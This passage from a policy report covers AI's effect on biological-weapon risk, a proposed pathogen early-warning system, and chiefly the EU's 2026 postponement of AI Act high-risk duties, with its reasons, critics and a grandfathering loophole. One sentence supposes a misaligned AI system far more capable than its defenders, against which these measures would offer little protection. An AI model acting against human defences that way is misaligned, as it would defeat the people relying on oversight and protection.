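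Biology is a harder case. The institute argues that AI helps attackers more than defenders, because attackers mainly lack knowledge, while defenders need factories, stockpiles and time. Whether AI makes a novice much more able to build a biological weapon is still in dispute, and the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025. But the early-warning system the institute recommends would be worth having for natural epidemics alone. It would cost $80 million a year and look for new pathogens in waste water and in samples from travellers and patients.

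These measures suit a government that cannot influence frontier AI development, because it can repair its own hospitals' software without anyone's permission. They would protect much less against a misaligned system far more capable than the defenders' own, so they don't settle the argument about capability development.

### The EU postpones its own rules

In July 2026 the European Union faced the evidence dilemma under a deadline. Its 2024 AI Act sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is, and the main duties for "high-risk" systems were due to begin on 2 August. On 8 July the EU adopted a law postponing them, which came into force six days before the deadline.

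| What the duties cover | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) puts the first two delays at 16 and 12 months. These delays gave companies much of what they had asked for. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens and Mistral, had called for a two-year "clock-stop", as Kroet reported.

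The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the EU postponed certain AI rules because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. It adds that starting on time would have raised costs too much. Members of the European Parliament also hoped to encourage European companies to use AI, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Two of the Parliament's committees backed their version of the postponement by 101 votes to 9.

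The reasons were at least partly good, since a company cannot easily follow an unfinished standard. According to *EDPB*, a summary from the Croatian regulator AZOP, the EU's data protection bodies accepted some of this but worried about fundamental rights. They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for duties such as transparency. That would have been a sensible compromise, because telling people about an AI system probably depends less on unfinished technical standards than certifying its accuracy does.

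*Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, repeats a charge by civil society groups that the companies calling for the pause were largely responsible for delaying the standards. The European Commission had first proposed that the duties start six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other aids were ready, or on the new dates at the latest. BEUC wanted any extension to be unconditional and impossible to renew. The final law uses fixed dates, which is an improvement if the charge is true, because companies should not control when their own obligations start.

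The delay could also become permanent for some systems. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act beyond high-level overviews* shows that the original law already exempted older systems. But postponement gives companies longer to qualify for the exemption. In April, the German Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky warned that this rewards companies for launching their riskiest systems early (quoted in Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Rapid progress limits the loophole somewhat, because a supplier that never changes its design will soon be selling an outdated product.

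For people affected by these systems, postponing the rules is closer to haste than to caution. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* notes that organisations already use AI in health, policing and public services, and criticises the EU for making the change without a proper impact assessment. Regulators will also learn less during the wait, because the EU has postponed two sources of information. Member states now have until August 2027, a year longer, to open a "sandbox" in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision. *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026) reports that the public register of high-risk systems will not open until the second half of 2027.

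Critics of the AI Act itself were also unhappy with the delay. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that companies may still be waiting for usable standards when the new dates arrive, and that too few organisations are qualified to certify products. If she is right, the EU will face the same choice in late 2027, with more high-risk systems already in use. A health ministry can act before then by writing the Act's requirements for documentation, human oversight and accuracy into its next contract, and refusing to buy from a supplier that won't accept them.
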